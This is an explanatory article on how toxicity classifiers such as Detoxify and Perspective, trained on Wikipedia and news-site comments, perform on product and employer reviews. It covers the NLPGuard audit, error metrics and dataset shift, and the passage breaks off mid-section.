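# How toxicity classifiers trained on online comments behave on product and company reviews

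## What are toxicity classifiers trained on, and how do reviews differ?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be toxic. Toxicity here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) define it in nearly those words in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, and call the task "inherently complex and subjective". They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit that produced much of the data and software in this field. News sites and forums use these scores to pick out comments for moderators to check, and researchers use them to estimate how much abuse a body of text contains.

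The best-known public toxicity classifiers were trained on comments from online discussions. Companies and researchers also run them on other kinds of text, including reviews of products, restaurants and employers. The kind of text a classifier was trained on is its source domain, and the kind it is used on is its target domain. Text from a different population than the training data is out-of-distribution, and a classifier's performance on its own test comments is a poor guide to its performance on such text.

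### How a classifier is made

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect a large number of comments and have crowdworkers, who are paid by the task through an online platform, judge whether each one is toxic. Several crowdworkers judge each comment because they often disagree. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), an early and influential study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, had at least ten people label each comment. It required crowdworkers to pass a ten-question test first and removed those whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70%. Agreement was still only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

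The developer then takes a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned about a language by predicting words in a very large body of text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a common choice. Fine-tuning continues the training on the labelled comments. The model scores a comment, and the training program compares the score with the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the difference. The labels record that a comment is toxic but not why. Borkan and colleagues point out that a model will often learn the simplest association that predicts the label, even if that association has nothing to do with toxicity.

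Wulczyn and colleagues worked before pretrained language models came into use, and trained simpler models on short strings of words or characters. They compared two ways of labelling comments that still affect how to read a score. If seven of ten crowdworkers call a comment an attack, the label can be 1, for the majority view, or 0.7, for the share who objected. A model trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most people would object, while one trained on shares estimates the share who would. Training on shares worked better, even for predicting the majority view. In both cases, a score of 0.9 means that the model predicts wide agreement that the comment is an attack, not that the attack is severe.

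Finally, whoever uses the classifier sets a threshold, the score above which a text is flagged. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 gives moderators fewer texts to read but lets more abuse through.

### The comments behind the public classifiers

Two datasets are the most widely used for training toxicity classifiers. The older one comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another's conduct. Wulczyn and colleagues drew on 63 million of these comments from 2004 to 2015. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were personal attacks, too few for a model to learn from, so they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. These comments were made around the time of each block, and 16.9% of them were attacks. Attacks made up 11.7% of the combined set, about thirteen times their share in the random sample.

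Those labels cover only personal attacks. A companion release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, contains crowdworkers' judgements of toxicity for over 100,000 talk-page comments. Jigsaw later released a larger set for a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle, and people usually mean this set when they refer to the Wikipedia toxicity data. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes a copy with 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments.

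The newer dataset, Civil Comments, is more than ten times as large. It comes from a commenting plugin of the same name that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017, and whose makers released their archive to the public when they shut down. Jigsaw then paid crowdworkers to rate about 1.8 million of the comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Borkan and colleagues report that 8.00% were labeled toxic. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reports that most comments had up to ten raters, and follows a common practice by counting a comment as toxic if a majority of its raters did. According to TensorFlow's description of the data, raters could not see the comment that a given comment replied to.

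Encyclopedia editors wrote the comments in one dataset, and readers of news sites wrote those in the other. Both groups were mostly responding to an article or to each other. People often call such sources "social media", but the term is loose because neither dataset comes from a social network such as Facebook or Twitter.

### Detoxify and Perspective

Detoxify is a set of free, downloadable classifiers that the company Unitary released in 2020, with "original", "unbiased" and multilingual versions. The original version is a BERT model fine-tuned on the Wikipedia competition data. The unbiased version is a related model, RoBERTa, fine-tuned on Civil Comments, so choosing a version of Detoxify also means choosing a source domain.

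Jigsaw runs the Perspective API on its own computers, and the service returns a score for each text a user sends. Google released it in 2017, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to the trade publication OODA Loop. Researchers widely used it as a standard measure of toxicity, although they could not examine the model directly and Jigsaw replaced the model from time to time. Borkan and colleagues compared the first and sixth versions and found that they behaved differently on comments that mention identity groups.

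Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day of service. Jigsaw handled requests for new access only until February 2026, and it is offering no direct help with migration. From January 2027, nobody will be able to rerun a published Perspective result or test the service on new reviews. Detoxify's models will remain available to anyone who has a copy.

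### Measuring errors

The usual measures of error are all calculated from one table of counts. As a made-up example, suppose a classifier processes 10,000 reviews, of which 100 are toxic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not toxic | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all texts that are toxic (here 1%). The flag rate is the share of all texts that the classifier flags (here 2.78%). Recall is the share of toxic texts that it flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that it flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic (80 of 278, or about 29%). F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum (here 0.42).

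A false positive rate of 2% sounds low, yet seven in ten of these flags are wrong. The cause is prevalence. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *p* prevalence, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *r* at 80% and *f* at 2%, precision is 98% on a test set that is half toxic, 78% at the 8% prevalence of Civil Comments, and 29% at 1%. Precision measured on one collection of texts therefore does not apply to a collection with a different prevalence, even if *r* and *f* stay the same. On its engineering blog, Yelp (2024), the site for reviews of local businesses, describes having this problem with its own review classifier, which did well on a test set with equal numbers of appropriate and inappropriate reviews. Inappropriate reviews are very rare in live traffic, so its engineers built mock traffic with various low prevalences and used it to choose a threshold that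 would give high precision.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a classifier's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so 1.0 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means guessing. The best model of Wulczyn and colleagues reached 0.966 on Wikipedia comments. AUC does not depend on the share of texts that are toxic, which makes it useful for comparing models but easy to misinterpret. If a classifier kept an AUC of 0.966 on reviews of which 1% were toxic, there would be 99 non-toxic reviews for each toxic one, and on average about three of them would score higher than the toxic review.

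All these measures except the flag rate require human labels for the target texts. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the one detailed study of company reviews, had no such labels for its reviews, so its results can't be used to calculate precision or recall.

### Reviews as a kind of text

Reviews are about things or organisations, while the labelling instructions for the Wikipedia attack data focus on attacks on people. Wulczyn and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether a comment attacked its recipient ("you suck"), attacked a third party ("Bob sucks"), quoted someone else's attack, or contained another kind of attack. A reviewer who writes that a vacuum cleaner sucks may be criticising it or praising its suction, but isn't attacking a person in either case.

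A review usually isn't a reply to anyone. Businesses can answer reviews on many sites, but the reviewer writes first, mostly for strangers deciding where to spend money. The definition of toxicity refers to people leaving a discussion, and it is unclear how that applies when there is no discussion. The mismatch is smaller than it looks in one respect, because the Civil Comments raters judged each comment without its context, and a review normally has no earlier messages.

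Reviews are partly meant for negative opinions. Yelp reported that 20% of the ratings its users gave in 2022 were one-star and 56% were five-star (Yelp (2023)). A reader of news comments might think a furious paragraph means the conversation has gone wrong, whereas a reader of reviews may find it useful. Yelp's content guidelines allow "colorful language" but forbid threats, harassment, lewdness and hate speech, though other platforms have different rules.

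Reviews also differ in vocabulary. They are full of product names, materials, colours, body parts and ailments, and some ordinary product words look violent or rude out of context, such as "kills" for an insecticide, "stabs" for a knife or "hard" for a mattress. A classifier trained on talk-page disputes and news comments has probably seen few such uses, though this is inferred from what the datasets contain and has not been measured on reviews. Review length varies by platform. Yelp put the average length of its recommended reviews at about 447 characters at the end of 2024, and cites a study by an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission in which half of Google's reviews had fewer than 100 characters, compared with 2% of Yelp's.

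Finally, a published review has already passed through moderation. People contributed about 22 million reviews to Yelp in 2025. Yelp says that its staff removed 11% of them, for all kinds of violation, and that its software left another 17% out of the recommended listings. Since 2023 Yelp has also used language models to flag possible hate speech, lewdness and threats before publication, with moderators making the decision. A classifier run on downloaded public reviews therefore gets only what remains, while the platform's own classifier runs on the unfiltered stream, where abuse is more common. A precision measured on one will not hold on the other. The Wikipedia data is closer to unfiltered, because Wulczyn and colleagues worked from the site's full edit history, which can preserve comments that editors later took down.

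### Abuse in reviews

Some reviews contain real abuse. In *Yelp is removing an exponentially increasing amount of racist restaurant reviews*, Klepper (2023) describes a review of the Curry Up Cafe, near Los Angeles, in which the reviewer refused to let a dog eat there "because they might cook him". Yelp removed it after the owner and several regular customers complained. The remark contains no slurs or swear words, so a classifier that relies on offensive vocabulary could easily miss it.

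Business owners can mark their Yelp pages as Asian-, Black-, Latinx- or LGBTQ-owned, and Yelp screens reviews of those pages before they appear. In 2022 it stopped more than 2,000 of these reviews as "hateful, racist or other potentially harmful content": 475 on Asian-owned pages, over 320 on Black-owned, over 800 on Latinx-owned and over 410 on LGBTQ-owned. Klepper, reporting for the Associated Press, calls all of them racist, but Yelp's category also includes other potentially harmful content. He reports that the number rose nearly tenfold from 2021 and attributes the increase partly to better detection.

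Removals kept rising, to more than 2,200 in 2023 (Yelp, 2024) and more than 2,600 in 2024. But the number of marked pages grew faster, from about 128,500 at the end of 2022 to roughly 254,000 two years later, adding up the four groups. Removals per thousand marked pages therefore fell from about 16 to about 10. The counts show that people keep posting racist and otherwise hateful reviews. But the counts are weak evidence that such reviews are becoming more common, because they depend on how many pages Yelp screens and how well.

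For 2025, Yelp announced only a broader total of more than 46,200 reviews removed in the United States for inappropriate content of any kind. That is about 0.2% of the 22 million reviews people contributed worldwide. The ratio is rough because it compares one country with the whole world, leaves out abuse that nobody caught, and uses a category that is not the same as toxicity. But if the prevalence of toxic reviews were near 0.2%, only about 7% of the reviews flagged by the classifier in the table above, with its 80% recall and 2% false positive rate, would be toxic.

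## What happened when a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments read company reviews?

NLPGuard is a method that finds the words a text classifier relies on and retrains the classifier to rely less on those that refer to protected attributes. These are characteristics covered by anti-discrimination law, such as race, religion and sexual orientation. Greco and colleagues developed the method on Wikipedia comments and then tried it on employees' reviews of their companies. They ran Detoxify's original model, which was trained on Wikipedia comments, on both sets of text.

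The researchers chose their measurements to test whether NLPGuard worked, not how accurate Detoxify was. Their results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about which words pushed the classifier towards a flag, but very little about whether the flags were right.

### The reviews

The dataset has 439,163 reviews of US companies, written between 2008 and 2020. Greco and colleagues do not name the site, but it is probably Glassdoor. *Pressure Test* (Šćepanović, Constantinides and colleagues, 2021) used about 440,000 Glassdoor reviews of large US companies from the same years, and the two studies share an author, Daniele Quercia.

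Reviewers on the site describe an employer's good and bad sides in separate fields, called *pros* and *cons*. Šćepanović and colleagues quote complaints such as "You will be pushed to the point of exhaustion" and "You could imagine how toxic the environment is". In the second, "toxic" describes a workplace, a sense that has little to do with rude language.

Several of the site's rules probably reduce abuse. Software and human moderators screen the reviews, readers can flag them, and an employee may post only one review per company per year. People who want to read other reviews in full must write one themselves, which brings in contributors with no particular grievance. The reviews are anonymous, though, and Greco and colleagues suggest that this leads some people to insult companies or individuals in public.

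Most reviews in data of this kind are about large employers. *Insider stories* (Sen, Quercia and colleagues, 2022) uses reviews from what appears to be the same site, and 88.7% of its dataset is about 104 companies with at least 1,000 reviews each. A toxicity classifier could behave differently on reviews of small firms, where "management" may be one person.

### What the classifier flagged

Detoxify's original model gives a text six scores, for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity. The study used the toxicity score. It counted an example sentence with a score of 0.53 as toxic, so the threshold was probably 0.5. The classifier scored each review's pros and cons separately, and the study counted the review as toxic if either score was above the threshold.

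| | Total | Flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pros | 439,163 | 853 | 0.2% |
| Cons | 439,163 | 6,495 | 1.5% |
| Reviews with either part flagged | 439,163 | 7,224 | 1.6% |
| Wikipedia test comments | 153,164 | 36,148 | 23.6% |

The counts of flagged pros and flagged cons add up to 7,348, 124 more than the number of flagged reviews, so 124 reviews had both parts flagged. Cons were flagged in 15% of the reviews with flagged pros, but in only 1.5% of all reviews. Something about certain reviewers, or the topics they chose, set off the classifier in both parts.

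Greco and colleagues think the flagged pros come from anger, writing that some people are so frustrated by their work that they "let off steam even in the *pros* field". This assumes that the flags are correct, which the study's own examples give reason to doubt. The classifier gave 0.53 to "I like this city! There are many black people!" and 0.88 to "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged." Both sentences are friendly, and a satisfied employee could write something similar about an office. Reviewers do use the pros field to praise how an employer treats different groups. Sen and colleagues quote one who listed "Respect for gender equality". The 853 flagged pros could be outbursts, sarcasm or praise for a diverse workplace.

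Greco and colleagues published no flagged reviews, although reading a few dozen would help a lot to settle the question. Their appendices contain the prompts, a list of test words for crowdworkers, running times and the scores of four example sentences about a city and a marriage bill. They also released a dictionary of the words they annotated across all their experiments, with 540 of 15,000 marked as protected attributes. On the software's download page, they say that full examples "will be available soon".

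The gap between reviews and Wikipedia comments is even wider than the totals suggest, because the classifier scored two texts for each review. It flagged about 0.8% of those texts, compared with 23.6% of Wikipedia comments. A flag rate rises with prevalence, recall and the false positive rate, and the study measured none of these on reviews, so the two rates can't show how much toxicity differed. Moderation may explain part of the gap, and the classifier may also have missed abuse unlike the kind found on Wikipedia. If toxic reviews are rare, the false positive rate cannot be much above 1.6%, but precision could still be high or low.

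### Finding the influential words

NLPGuard's audit begins with the texts that the classifier has flagged, in this case the 7,348 pros and cons. Greco and colleagues analysed each one with Integrated Gradients, a 2017 technique that divides a classifier's score among the words of a text. The technique moves in small steps from a neutral baseline, such as a blank input, to the real text. At each step it measures how much the toxicity score would change if a word's representation changed slightly, and it adds up these measurements for each word.

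A neural network represents a text as a long list of numbers. If *F* is the classifier's score, *x* the list for the real text and *b* the list for the baseline, the contribution of the *i*-th number is

(*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*b* + *t*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*xᵢ*] d*t*.

The classifier represents each word as several hundred numbers, and the word's score is the sum of their contributions. The word scores in a text add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*), the text's toxicity score minus the baseline's. A word with a high positive score made the classifier more likely to flag the text, while a word with a negative score made it less likely.

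The researchers chose Integrated Gradients after comparing it on Wikipedia comments with SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words and measures how the classifier's score changes. The results were largely similar, with 307 words appearing in both methods' top 400. Integrated Gradients took about 0.2 seconds per text, while SHAP took 30 seconds.

A word's score can differ from one text to another, so NLPGuard averages its scores across all its occurrences in the flagged texts. The 400 words with the highest averages go on to the next stage.

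The cut-off of 400 words also comes from Wikipedia. When Greco and colleagues deleted the top-ranked words from the test comments, the classifier's F1 fell steeply, especially over the first 250 words, then more slowly after about 400, roughly 10% of the list. They used the same cut-off for reviews, where they could not repeat the deletion test without human labels. They do not report how long the full list of review words was, so the top 400 may be a larger share of that list than it was on Wikipedia.

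### Deciding which words are protected attributes

GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then sorted the 400 words. The researchers gave it definitions of the nine characteristics in the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010: race, sex, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. For each word, the model chose one of the nine or "None", rated the reliability of its answer from 0 to 100, and explained its choice. It assigned "homosexual" to sexual orientation with a rating of 100, and "headscarf" to religion or belief with a rating of 90. The researchers consider it a strength that their method finds words like "headscarf", which do not name a religious group but which a classifier can use to infer a person's religion.

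GPT-3.5-Turbo marked 76 (19%) of the 400 review words as protected attributes, compared with 93 of 400 (23%) for Wikipedia comments. Greco and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies significantly on protected attributes even on text that differs from its training data.

These figures depend on the judgement of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the researchers checked only on the Wikipedia words. Two experts from their own team independently labelled the same 400 words and marked 72 and 66. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 (kappa is read in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha). GPT-3.5-Turbo's kappa was 0.67 with one expert and 0.56 with the other. A majority vote of crowdworkers marked 108 words and agreed less with the experts, at 0.48 and 0.44. A fixed dictionary of 51 terms from earlier research matched only 9 of the 400 words, so an audit based on it would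 have missed most of the words the experts marked.

The language model was therefore a reasonable substitute for the experts, but it marked 29% to 41% more words than they did. If it overmarked the review words at the same rate, the experts would have marked 54 to 59 of them, or around 14%. This estimate is rough because nobody checked the review list, and the model might be more or less accurate on workplace vocabulary.

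The same procedure produced lower figures for other classifiers. For a model that classified the sentiment of posts about Indian elections, 8% of the most influential negative words and 6% of the positive ones were protected attributes. For models that predicted people's occupations from their biographies, the share ranged from 5% for attorneys to 11% for nurses. These lower figures make it less likely that the toxicity result comes only from labelling too many words as protected attributes. The comparison is rough because the texts differ in how often they mention social groups. A better comparison would use the share of protected attributes among all the words in the flagged reviews, which the study does not report.

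### Why 19% of words is not 19% of decisions

The averaging step ranks words by their average score, regardless of how often they occur, so the main result does not mean that protected attributes caused about a fifth of the flags. In a made-up example, one word occurs twice in the flagged reviews with an average score of 0.6, and another occurs 2,000 times with an average of 0.3. The rare word ranks higher, although its scores add up to only 1.2 and those of the common word add up to 600.

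Greco and colleagues divided each word's total score by its frequency to find words that are rare but important. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), who studied another word-scoring method called Anchor in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out that averaging promotes rare terms that matter only in insignificant cases. Simply adding up the scores has the opposite fault, because common words such as "the" pick up a little noise each time they occur and end up near the top. So neither ranking reliably shows which words drive a classifier's decisions overall.

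The study does not report how often each of the 76 protected attributes occurred, so they could have appeared in few of the 7,348 flagged texts or in most of them. According to NLPGuard's *Explainer API Documentation*, a word needs only two occurrences to enter the ranking under the software's default settings. If each attribute had occurred just twice, together they would have appeared in at most 152 texts, or about 2%.

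A word with a high influence score may not have changed whether a text was flagged. Another of the study's examples is hostile and full of swearing, and ends by mentioning that a city has many black people. The original classifier gave it a toxicity score of 0.99. After retraining, "black" no longer contributed, but the sentence still scored 0.98 because of the swear words. "Black" was influential in the original prediction by the audit's standards, but the sentence would have been flagged without it. Mor and colleagues judge a list of influential words by deleting those words and recording how far the classifier's scores fall. The same check on the 76 words would have shown, without human labels, how many flagged reviews depended on them.

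The audit also covers only texts that the classifier flagged. If the word "Muslim" appeared in a thousand reviews and the classifier flagged only three of them, the ranking would use only those three. A high average therefore does not mean that the word usually causes a flag.

### Words without their sentences

GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each word without the review it came from. NLPGuard's *Identifier API Documentation* shows that the annotation function receives only a single word. Greco and colleagues acknowledge the problem and illustrate it with "black", which refers to race in "If you are a guy (black) or lesbian you get hired fast" but to the color of furniture in "I bought a new black desk". Their procedure gives the word the same label in both sentences. In a small follow-up experiment, they gave the language model up to ten sentences containing each word, and the new labels overlapped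 with the old ones by only 75%.

The 76 words can refer to a protected attribute, but it is unknown how many did so in the flagged reviews. In a company review, "old" may describe a colleague or a computer system, and "maternity" may be part of a complaint about leave. These two words are guesses about what the list might contain.

The count may also include slurs. The language model was prompted to say which category a word belongs to, but not whether the word is neutral or insulting, so it could reasonably mark a racial slur as a protected attribute because the slur refers to race. A toxicity classifier should give weight to a slur, but giving the same weight to "black" or "gay" is a mistake. A count that combines the two overstates the problem, and we can't tell by how much without the list of review words.

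*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) uses a prompt containing the whole text to check whether a keyword refers to a person with a given attribute. The answer should be "no" for animals, objects and events, and "unsure" if the reference is unclear. A second prompt is used to classify the regard expressed for that person as positive, negative or neutral. Used on flagged reviews, the two prompts could distinguish a black desk from a black colleague, and praise for the colleague from an attack.

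### Retraining the classifier

NLPGuard's last stage alters the training data. Greco and colleagues used the 76 words from the review audit to make two new versions of the Wikipedia comments that Detoxify's original model was trained on. One method, which they call sentence removal, deleted every comment that contained any of the words, about 6,000 comments or 4% of the total. The other, word removal, deleted only the words and kept the rest of each comment. They then trained a new BERT model on each version, ran both models on all the reviews, and repeated the audit.

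| Model | Protected attributes in the top 400 review words | Of these, already on the original list | Macro F1 on Wikipedia | Mean AUC on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | – | 0.815 | 0.986 |
| Sentence removal | 16 | 8 | 0.824 | 0.979 |
| Word removal | 19 | 11 | 0.825 | 0.983 |

Both methods removed most of the original 76 words from the list, but eight new protected attributes appeared in each case. The total number of protected attributes fell by 79% with sentence removal and 75% with word removal. When the researchers applied both methods to the 93 words from the Wikipedia audit, the total fell by about 60%, to 37 and 40. On Wikipedia they also tried replacing the words with synonyms or more general terms. This left between 51 and 80 protected attributes in the top 400, possibly because some replacements were protected attributes themselves.

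The accuracy columns in the review table show performance on Wikipedia comments, and only 42% of the test comments have human labels. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for toxic comments and the F1 for non-toxic ones. The study also reports a weighted F1, which gives more weight to the larger, non-toxic class. The original model's weighted F1 was 0.926. Together, its macro and weighted scores imply an F1 between 0.63 and 0.70 for toxic comments, so the classifier made a fair number of mistakes even on Wikipedia comments.

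Macro F1 rose by about one percentage point after retraining, and AUC fell slightly. The researchers did not train a comparison model in the same way on the unaltered comments, so some of these small differences may come from the new training run rather than the deletions. They observed fewer false positives on Wikipedia with both removal methods but give no count. In their examples, which come from a model retrained with the Wikipedia words, the score for the friendly sentence about black people fell from 0.53 to 0.00, and the score for the one about gay people fell from 0.88 to 0.16.

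There is no comparable evidence for reviews. A retrained model might have cleared hundreds of harmless reviews, or it might have flagged nearly the same 7,224 for slightly different reasons. Greco and colleagues reclassified every review with each new model but did not publish the new flag counts. Those counts would have shown how many decisions changed, though not which flags were correct.

### Fairness through unawareness

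Greco and colleagues judge success by "fairness through unawareness". Under the definition they adopt, an algorithm is fair if its decisions make no explicit use of protected attributes. For loan decisions, a bank can leave out race if the data has a column for it. Text has no such column, so the researchers adapt the definition to say that a classifier should not use words associated with protected characteristics unless they are necessary for the task. They measure progress by counting how many of these words remain in the top 400.

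This approach requires no toxicity labels for the target domain and no information about who wrote each review, which an anonymous site would not have. It can cover all nine legal categories together, whereas much of the earlier work dealt with one or two at a time, usually race and gender. The user can also exempt a category that the task requires.

But it concerns how a classifier reaches its decisions, while a reviewer whose harmless post is removed is affected by the decision itself. A classifier could ignore every word on the list and still wrongly flag more posts from one group than from another, for example because it reacts to a dialect or to subjects that group writes about more often. To detect this, researchers would have to compare false positive rates between groups, which requires labels.

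A classifier also sometimes needs the name of a group to recognize toxicity. Without the word "Muslims", the invented review "Too many Muslims work here" could be a complaint about overstaffing. A classifier that has learned to disregard the word will be less likely to flag "My Muslim colleagues are wonderful", as intended, but it may also miss the hostile review. Sentence removal is most likely to cause this, because it deletes training comments that attack a group along with those that mention it innocently. Detoxify has a separate score for attacks on identity, which could have revealed such a loss, but the study reports only the average AUC over all six scores. On Wikipedia comments, that average fell by 0.007 with sentence removal and by 0.003 with word removal.

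## Why does a change of vocabulary make a classifier less accurate?

A toxicity classifier scores reviews wrongly when words it learned to associate with toxicity mean something else in reviews, when abusive reviewers use words that were missing from the training comments, or when harmless product vocabulary resembles something toxic. Theory and experiments on other kinds of text explain how this happens, but nobody has measured how much each problem contributes to the errors on reviews.

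### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be a text and *y* its correct label, toxic or non-toxic. *P*(*x*) is the probability of drawing that text from a domain, and *P*(*y* | *x*), the labelling rule, is the probability that the text deserves the label. *P*(*y*) is the prevalence of each label, and *P*(*x* | *y*) is the probability of drawing the text from among those with label *y*. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses these quantities to define three ways in which a target domain (*t*) can differ from a source domain (*s*).

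In covariate shift, the texts change but the labelling rule holds:

*Pₛ*(*x*) ≠ *Pₜ*(*x*), while *Pₛ*(*y* | *x*) = *Pₜ*(*y* | *x*).

Reviewers write about mattresses and battery life, which Wikipedia editors rarely discuss, but "the owner is a moron" should get the same label in a review as in a Wikipedia comment. A classifier that had learned the labelling rule perfectly would be just as accurate on reviews, but real classifiers only approximate the rule, and they do so best on the kinds of text that were common in training.

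In prior probability shift, toxic texts become rarer or more common but look the same as before:

*Pₛ*(*y*) ≠ *Pₜ*(*y*), while *Pₛ*(*x* | *y*) = *Pₜ*(*x* | *y*).

If the only difference were that 10% of comments but 0.2% of reviews were toxic, and abusive reviewers wrote just like abusive commenters, a classifier's recall and false positive rate would stay the same, but its precision would fall sharply.

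In concept shift, the same text deserves a different label:

*Pₛ*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *Pₜ*(*y* | *x*).

A comment calling another editor's work "absolute garbage" could drive that editor out of a discussion, but the same phrase is ordinary criticism in a review of a blender.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term "concept shift" only when *P*(*x*), the distribution of texts, stays the same, and it plainly differs between comments and reviews. They put changes in both the texts and the labelling rule in a separate category, which they think is rarer and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". This is partly because researchers cannot tell from unlabelled texts which kind of shift has happened. Tasche (2023) points out that different combinations of texts and labels can produce exactly the same collection of texts, so even a million unlabelled reviews would not be enough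 to identify the shift unless the researcher assumed in advance what had stayed the same.

### One word in two domains

In a made-up example, 10% of comments are toxic, and a particular word occurs in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of non-toxic ones, so it is six times as common in toxic comments. Among 10,000 comments, the word appears in 30 of the 1,000 toxic ones and 45 of the 9,000 non-toxic ones. Therefore 30 of the 75 comments with the word, or 40%, are toxic.

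Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. The odds before seeing the word are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Multiplying them by six gives 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. A simple classifier such as logistic regression stores these numbers as logarithms and adds them. Its baseline is ln(1/9) = −2.20, the word's weight is ln 6 = 1.79, and the total of −0.41 converts back to 40%.

Now suppose the word is "kills", the reviews are of insecticides, and 0.2% of them are toxic. The word occurs in 5% of toxic reviews and 5% of non-toxic ones, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Of 10,000 reviews, 20 are toxic and one of these contains the word, as do 499 of the 9,980 non-toxic reviews. A review with the word therefore has a 1 in 500 (0.2%) chance of being toxic, the same as a review without it. But the classifier still uses its old baseline and its old weight for the word, so it gives a probability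 of 40%, 200 times too high.

Correcting the baseline for the lower prevalence removes only part of the error. The odds become (0.002/0.998) × 6, or a probability of about 1.2%, which is still six times too high. The correction also lowers every review's score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so it leaves the order of the reviews unchanged and achieves no more than a higher threshold would. To rank the insecticide review with the other harmless ones, the developer has to change the weight of the word, which requires evidence about how reviewers use it.

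A score of 40% would not cross a threshold of 50%. But if a review contains two such words and the classifier treats them as independent evidence, the odds rise to 36 to 9, a score of 80%. Several words weakly associated with toxicity can therefore get a review flagged even if none of them would alone.

A classifier can also miss an insult. A simple classifier has no weight for a word that was absent from its training comments, so an insult that only restaurant reviewers use would add nothing to the score.

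### What changes in a contextual model

Detoxify's models calculate a word's effect from the whole sentence instead of giving each word a fixed weight. This should help with "kills", but it doesn't remove the problem, for three reasons.

One reason is the way these models process rare words. BERT has a list of about 30,000 words and word fragments, and its tokenizer splits any unlisted word into listed fragments. A product name such as "FreeRTOS" becomes several short pieces. No word is completely unknown to the model, but it processes each piece using what it learned from other words that contain it.

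Another reason is that the fine-tuning data may include few examples of a word's relevant sense. A contextual model represents the same word differently in different contexts (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020, *Domain Divergences*), and BERT's pretraining text probably mentioned insecticides that kill ants. But the model learns which representations go with toxicity only from the labelled comments. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) sorted the Wikipedia toxicity data into 20 topics using a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share. "Kill" and "die" were among the top words of a topic whose toxic comments included physical threats, often against Muslims and Jews. "Suck" was a top word of another, in which most of the toxic comments contained sexual slurs. Most comments in topics like these were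 not toxic, so the classifier did see harmless text with similar vocabulary, but probably very little about ants or vacuum cleaners.

Familiar words can also hide abuse. In *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a Chinese version of RoBERTa on offensive comments and tested it on three pairs of neutral and hostile sentences containing the words for "ordinary", "good-looking" and "protect". The classifier correctly passed the neutral sentences, but it also passed the hostile ones, including a remark that never being born would be the best protection for some women. Because the pairs were chosen as examples, they do not show how common the problem is.

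The last reason is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a spurious correlation because it is an easy way to predict the training labels. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found that 54% of comments in the Wikipedia data, but only 18% of the toxic ones, were about Wikipedia's own business, with top words such as "page", "edit" and "article". Based on their counts, about 3% of these comments were toxic, compared with more than 17% of comments on general topics, whose top words included "think", "want", "time" and "life". A classifier can therefore reduce its training error by treating discussion of pages and edits as a sign that a comment is harmless. Reviews contain little such discussion, so they may get a higher toxicity score even when they contain no insults.

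To test the effect of topics, the researchers trained BERT only on comments about Wikipedia's business, using 3,000 toxic comments and either 3,000 or 27,000 normal ones, and ran it on tweets. It caught more abusive tweets than classifiers trained on the other topics but wrongly flagged many more normal ones. They concluded that it was labelling text as toxic because the text differed from the harmless comments it had learned from. When they trained on the full dataset without the normal comments on topics about Wikipedia's business, which made up more than half of all the normal comments, accuracy rose slightly on every class of tweet and did not fall on Wikipedia comments.

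The shortcut is probably much weaker in a classifier trained on all the comments. Detoxify's original model, for example, flagged very few of the company reviews, so it can't have been treating everything unlike Wikipedia talk as toxic. The shortcut may still have pushed some borderline reviews over the threshold.

### Jargon and foreign names in Perspective

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) includes examples of harmless vocabulary raising the toxicity score that Perspective gives a text. The study used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into an opening, called the prompt, and a continuation. The dataset's creators had scored the texts with Perspective before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023, after Jigsaw had updated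 Perspective, and the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

Texts with technical jargon and non-American names were among those whose scores fell most:

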